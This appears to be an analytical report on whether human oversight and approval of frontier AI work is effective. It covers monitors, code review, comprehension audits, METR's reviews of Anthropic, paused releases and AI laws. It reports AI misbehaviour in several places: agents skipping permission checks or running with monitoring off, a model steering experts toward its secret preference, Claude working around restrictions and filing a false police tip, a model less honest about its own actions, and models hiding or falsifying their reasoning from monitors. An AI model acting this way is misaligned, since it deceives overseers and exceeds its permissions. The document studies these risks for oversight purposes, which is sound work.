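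Automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI filter what human reviewers see. Apollo Research tested what these monitors miss by planting failures of varying severity in real transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues know of no similar published test of the human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate its summaries or its human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Some activity may never reach a reviewer, since OpenAI's agents have started work with the monitoring switched off.

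### Experiments on human checking

Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on software developers learning a new programming library. Developers who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they did not save a significant amount of time. Reading and debugging are the skills a reviewer needs. An experienced researcher working on familiar code might lose less, but people at an AI company often have to learn new methods in order to judge them.

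The participants in a trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin of Anthropic were in a position closer to an approver's. They were experts making judgement calls about research, and they chose the option their AI agent secretly favoured 86% of the time.

Pistillo and colleagues report the 86% without a figure for how often experts would have chosen the favoured option without the agents, so the size of the agents' influence is unclear. If the experts would have picked that option half the time, the agents raised its share by 36 percentage points. If they would have picked it 80% of the time, the agents added only six. The 86% is therefore a warning about biased advice, but it doesn't measure how often experts give in to it.

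Bodkin and colleagues analysed code review in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. Among regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted nearly tripled. Excluding changes from a few accounts that submit in bulk, people still reviewed most changes, including about 80% of those with no detectable AI use. But comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier rate for changes with no detectable AI use, and to 36% for changes with it.

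The amount of code nearly tripled while review comments per line fell by somewhat more than half, so the total number of comments stayed about the same or rose slightly. This is consistent with reviewers spreading a fixed amount of attention over more code. However, some of the new code may have needed fewer comments, and review inside a frontier company may work differently.

The 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, usually with automated tools, got the least review, and their review rate also fell the most. People reviewed about half of these changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by the end of the period, or about 40% counting only projects that were active throughout.

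In a 1996 experiment, Mosier and colleagues found that people who feel accountable for a decision check more and are less likely to rely on automation uncritically. A company might therefore get better judgements from one named approver than from a large committee in which nobody feels responsible.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

An approver who accepts nearly every request may still be catching most of the flawed ones. If 50 of 1,000 requests have a serious flaw, a careful approver might refuse 40 of those and ten sound ones. A careless approver might refuse 50 requests at random, which on average would include two or three of the flawed ones. Both accept 95% of requests, but the first catches 80% of the flaws and the second about 5%.

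A high acceptance rate may also mean that few bad requests reach the formal stage, because the agents test their ideas thoroughly or the head of research talks them out of bad ones early. But the rate leaves out whatever agents do while skipping permission checks, as many did on the Atria Dawn project.

Planting flawed requests quickly shows which of the two approvers is careful. Of 20 planted requests, the careful approver would catch about 16 and the careless one about one. Other industries already do this. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of weapons onto airport staff's X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the tester already knows. Pistillo and colleagues caution that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how many flaws people catch in ordinary work.

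Planted requests suit frequent decisions, such as permission requests and code changes. A company may start only a few large training runs a year, so 20 fake proposals would outnumber the real ones and the approvers would soon notice. Each fake proposal would also need months of convincing results to support it.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to test what people understand about real work. Independent experts would choose a piece of research, such as a change to the training recipe, and question the people responsible for it, as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis.

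The auditors first study the code, the experiments and the records without telling the team. They call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram, and ask questions for up to about ninety minutes. The team may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers. Different people can answer different questions, as long as each important aspect of the work has someone who can explain it. The auditors also look for evidence that the team understood the work when it went ahead and didn't just learn about it afterwards.

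The team needs to thoroughly understand the design, the behaviour of the code and the reasons for its decisions, and to know the results well. It does not have to explain the resulting model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands.

If a team fails, the company pauses the release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team closes the gap in its knowledge. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company withdraws the affected releases. The team can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. Bodkin and colleagues know of no other published scheme that makes human understanding a condition for continuing to develop frontier AI.

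Auditors can examine only a sample. If a share f of the company's work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of the work would fail, 22 audits have a 90% chance of including a failure. If 25% would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance. Auditors can improve the odds by also choosing work that looks risky, for example because people reviewed it less than usual. The method is good at finding a widespread loss of understanding, but it could easily miss a single change that makes a model dangerous.

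A pilot with 22 audits would take two outside auditors about three months. Bodkin and colleagues estimate 1,000 hours of auditor time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 45 and seven hours per audit, not counting onboarding and setting up access. A large AI company could easily afford this, but few outsiders have the necessary expertise. A pause after a failed audit could cost far more than the audit itself. The pilot would not include binding pauses, so it would not show whether a company would accept them.

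The idea has no track record, and a pilot might be hard to interpret. If the auditors found no gaps, either the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy. The audits also test the researchers, not the person who approves the training run. The head of research would benefit indirectly, because somebody in the company could answer her questions without asking an agent. But a team could pass every audit and still not know that its model was misaligned, because the standard does not require anyone to explain the model's behaviour.

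Bodkin and colleagues welcome AI review as an addition to human review, but want people to keep understanding the research until a strong safety case shows that they no longer need to. Even if AI reviewers soon understand the work better than any person, someone would still have to be able to judge that safety case.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR published its assessment of the evidence Anthropic uses to argue that its models are safe enough. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published the report under review, which covers the period to 15 July, on 14 August. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February.

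To support that rating, Anthropic says its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. If they do have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low. This was their best guess, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on trust in the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

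Someone deciding whether to deploy the next model would need to know those reasons as well as the verdict. Confidence based on limited capability weakens as models improve. If the next model is much more capable, METR's agreement about the July models is of little use in judging it, and the company would have to rely more on the evidence that METR found inadequate.

Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which included examples Anthropic withheld from the public. The examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold them, since examples of failed monitoring could help someone evade it. But a legislator or customer who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every sentence in that version was true. The head of research faces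 the same problem with her agents' summaries, and OpenBrain's committee faces a worse one with Agent-5.

METR's reviewers also had limited information. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication, but did neither. The review was not an approval step, because it appeared more than three months after the period it covered and METR had no power to stop a deployment.

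Outside review can still improve the evidence for later decisions. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

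For that second review, METR had access to much more of the company's private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still tell readers that important evidence was missing and describe its subject in general terms. METR also could not check everything, since a planned verification of how much compute Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped midway through the assessment, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

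Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even researchers at METR and Anthropic who had access to it remained uncertain about what it meant.

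## Whether leaders refuse when a rival is close

Even if reviewers recognise that a model is dangerous, the company's leaders have to be willing to stop it. *AI 2027* has one ending in which the vote is 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 and another in which it is 6–4 to slow down. Tabletop exercises let people face such decisions repeatedly, and AI companies faced several real ones during 2026.

### Players in exercises

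In a tabletop exercise, people play governments and companies, decide what to do each turn, and learn the consequences from a facilitator. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 of these exercises. On its *About Us* page, it invites people to request the exercise or run it themselves, so many players are presumably already interested in AI risk.

In the exercises that began without a deal between the US and China, leaders sometimes shut AI development down, but usually too late. The players tended to wait until the danger was obvious, such as when an AI had escaped. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes on warning signs alone, so its members have to act earlier than the players usually did.

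Another exercise, Intelligence Rising, focuses on the race itself. Its players represent states such as the US and China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators who ran 43 games over four years saw races destabilise the simulated world and players repeatedly reach international agreements, which then came under strain. These are the facilitators' impressions, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

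Neither set of games yields a usable figure for how often the leading developer slows down, and even a precise figure would be a limited guide to what real developers would do. If the leader had slowed down in time in 9 of 90 games, sampling error alone would leave the true rate for such games between about 5% and 18%, but that rate would describe people spending an afternoon on a game. Players lose no revenue by pausing and endanger nobody by racing, so the games could exaggerate either caution or recklessness. The facilitator also decides how much a pause achieves, and players who have seen one fail may not try another.

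The games are more useful for finding ways a policy can fail. The players who restricted compute couldn't see how companies used what they had left, and so discovered a flaw that the AI Futures Project could then try to fix in *AI 2040*.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

Companies face consequences for real decisions, but they choose which decisions to publicise. A company that holds a model back may want credit for it, while one that approves a model after an internal argument has little reason to mention the argument. The public cases show that leaders can refuse, but not how often they do.

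In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had become less honest with users about what it had or hadn't done and more likely to proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

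This looks like binding approval of a release. The reviewers had test results comparing the model with its predecessor, and their refusal took effect while competitors were releasing models. The decision was also much easier than the one about Agent-4, because OpenAI had direct rather than circumstantial evidence and could keep selling its existing models. Its customers also had only a short wait for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

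The refusal covered only the release. OpenAI's rules treat research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate decisions, so the company's researchers could still use a model that is too deceptive for customers. Jain's second complaint would matter there too, since an agent that doesn't ask permission works poorly with any approval step.

### Anthropic's restrictions and delays

In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, with no public end date, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. It did so despite judging the overall impact to be minimal. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reports that US government agencies ran some of the sites, and that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model had submitted a false tip to a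 Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and two months passed before anyone detected and reported it.

This time, the evidence was harm that had already happened, as in the exercises where players acted only after an escape. The suspension also did little to set Anthropic back in the race. Evaluations without the live internet may be less realistic, but training and research can continue.

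At the end of November, Anthropic postponed its next generation of models, moving the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company wants at least six more weeks to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Chief executive Dario Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week halt to all progress would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

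EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the delay applies only to pretraining, not to the rest of the company's research and development. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better algorithms and use whatever they find in the postponed run. The delay therefore probably sets the company back by less than six weeks.

No incident prompted Anthropic to delay training its latest AI model. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". This counts against the idea that leaders act only after visible harm. However, Anthropic had a summer of misbehaviour by AI systems across the industry to consider, rather than harmless-looking evidence of one model's good behaviour.

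Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares rose on the news of the delay. A share price can move for many reasons on a single day, but executives who assume that any delay will frighten shareholders now have a counterexample.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is not convinced by Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when it loses out in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances force its decision in ways that are not obvious. An outsider cannot easily tell a voluntary delay from one the company would have needed anyway, for instance because its security was not ready.

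OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August was a similar decision. In both cases, a company's leaders chose to wait for weeks, on terms they set themselves. OpenBrain's safety team asks for a halt with no end date, which is much harder to grant.

### A promise withdrawn and a request without a pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which applied whatever competitors did. Without such a commitment, leaders have to decide each time whether a close rival is a reason to continue, when the pressure is greatest and the people who want to continue have the most arguments for doing so. The Center for AI Safety cited the change in a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

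Nine months after dropping the commitments, Anthropic delayed its next model. Leaders may therefore still refuse when no rule obliges them to, but they can also end the delay whenever they like. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is much harder to establish than doubts about one model, and it resembles the burden of proof that OpenBrain places on its sceptics.

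The other case came in early December. The *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptographic systems. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

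The companies may have declined the request, or they may still have been negotiating. Restricting access also partly meets what the agency reportedly wanted. The case is weak evidence about AI research in general, since it concerns one scientific field and the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. It does show that a request from a powerful agency is not an approval step, because the companies could carry on while they considered it.

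The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing this research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. OpenBrain's executives make much the same argument about DeepCent. The argument is stronger in cryptography, where early warning gives defenders time to replace a broken system, than in AI, where building a dangerous model first does not by itself protect anyone from the next one.

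### The staff debate about unreleased models

Some employees want their companies to go further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that these models are difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

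Some staff think the problem is fixable, and others think the companies should stop training new models. People have also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

Keeping models internal would leave the feedback loop in the takeoff scenarios intact, even though it might sound cautious. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 internal and gives up sales but none of the research speed-up. If leaders treat this as their main form of restraint, they could refuse every release and still have a software intelligence explosion.

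Anthropic appears to accept part of this point. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility covers its own use of models. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

Several of the employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people who knew what release would involve feared that executives would put profits first. The employees are anonymous, and those who worry most are probably the most willing to talk to a journalist. If they are right, though, only executives can refuse approval, and they do not believe the evidence their own employees have.

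### Two weeks without the new model

The outcome of these scenarios depends on whether a company will stop using a model for AI research. Cancelling a launch or disconnecting an evaluation from the internet doesn't stop that use. Even the Trump administration's decision earlier in 2026 to stop a Claude model concerned its deployment to users. There is no well-documented public case of a company finishing a frontier model and then deciding not to use it for research at all because it found the model dangerous.

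The closest example is Anthropic's waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to improve future models. Constantin reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might become longer.

The rule limits the right activity, and it costs less than two weeks because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the previous model speeds up research by a factor of *a* and the new one by a factor of *b*. During the wait, the company makes 14*a* days' worth of ordinary progress instead of 14*b*. Once it has the new model, it needs this long to make up the difference:

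days lost = 14 × (1 − *a*/*b*)

Lifland and colleagues estimate Anthropic's speed-up from AI at 1.7 times. If a new model would raise that to 2, waiting 14 days to use it would set the company back about two days. A company using Safer-1, with a speed-up of 20, instead of Agent-4, with a speed-up of 70, would lose ten days over the same wait. The loss is always less than 14 days, so even a company with a rival two months behind could wait this long for a few important models and stay ahead.

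It is less clear whether a fixed wait gives anyone the power to refuse. It gives reviewers time, which is one of the four conditions for binding approval. But unless someone must approve each model on the fifteenth day, a model that worries the reviewers will be deployed along with the others. Two weeks might also be too short to find a hidden goal, since OpenBrain's researchers need help from isolated copies of Agent-4 to prove that the model is misaligned.

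Outsiders may at least be able to find out whether the company keeps to its rule. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. According to Ortutay, Amodei wants such people to assess safety practices independently. That would not in itself let them veto a model, but an executive might hesitate to break a public promise in front of them.

### No law requires approval

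In the EU, California and New York, developers of the most advanced models must follow their own safety protocols and report serious incidents. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* compares how the three laws enforce these requirements.

| Law | Audits | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Internal, with details to be confirmed | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Not required | $1 million |
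| New York's RAISE Act | Internal review | $1–3 million |

None of these laws requires a company to get an official's permission before using a model for its own research. SB 53 focuses on deployment, according to *California's SB 53* from the Future of Privacy Forum. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes how New York brought its law into line with California's in March 2026.

SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. The developer must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the office does not approve anything.

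Even so, the law could give some force to a company's own approval step. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face civil penalties, according to the law firm Freshfields. If the framework required a named executive to approve internal deployment, deploying without that approval might be a violation. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is also small for a large developer. California can charge at most $1 million per violation, and Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public.

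An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was stricter. It would have required annual independent audits and set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. It would also have barred developers from using a model, except to train and test it, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause critical harm.

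In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its message to the companies as press ahead and "police yourselves". A board that takes oversight seriously could insist on approving internal deployment, but the accord leaves that to each company.

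Amodei wants Congress to require companies to assess the risks every time they start training a frontier model or deploying one internally, and to have government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people. It would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

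Such a law would make it easier for an American company to refuse, because its closest competitors would face the same limits. A delay like Anthropic's would no longer give OpenAI or Google an advantage. The law would not restrain a Chinese developer, so the argument that OpenBrain's executives make about DeepCent would still apply. Amodei answers that the US can hold China back in other ways, such as export controls on chips, and can use part of its lead to be careful.
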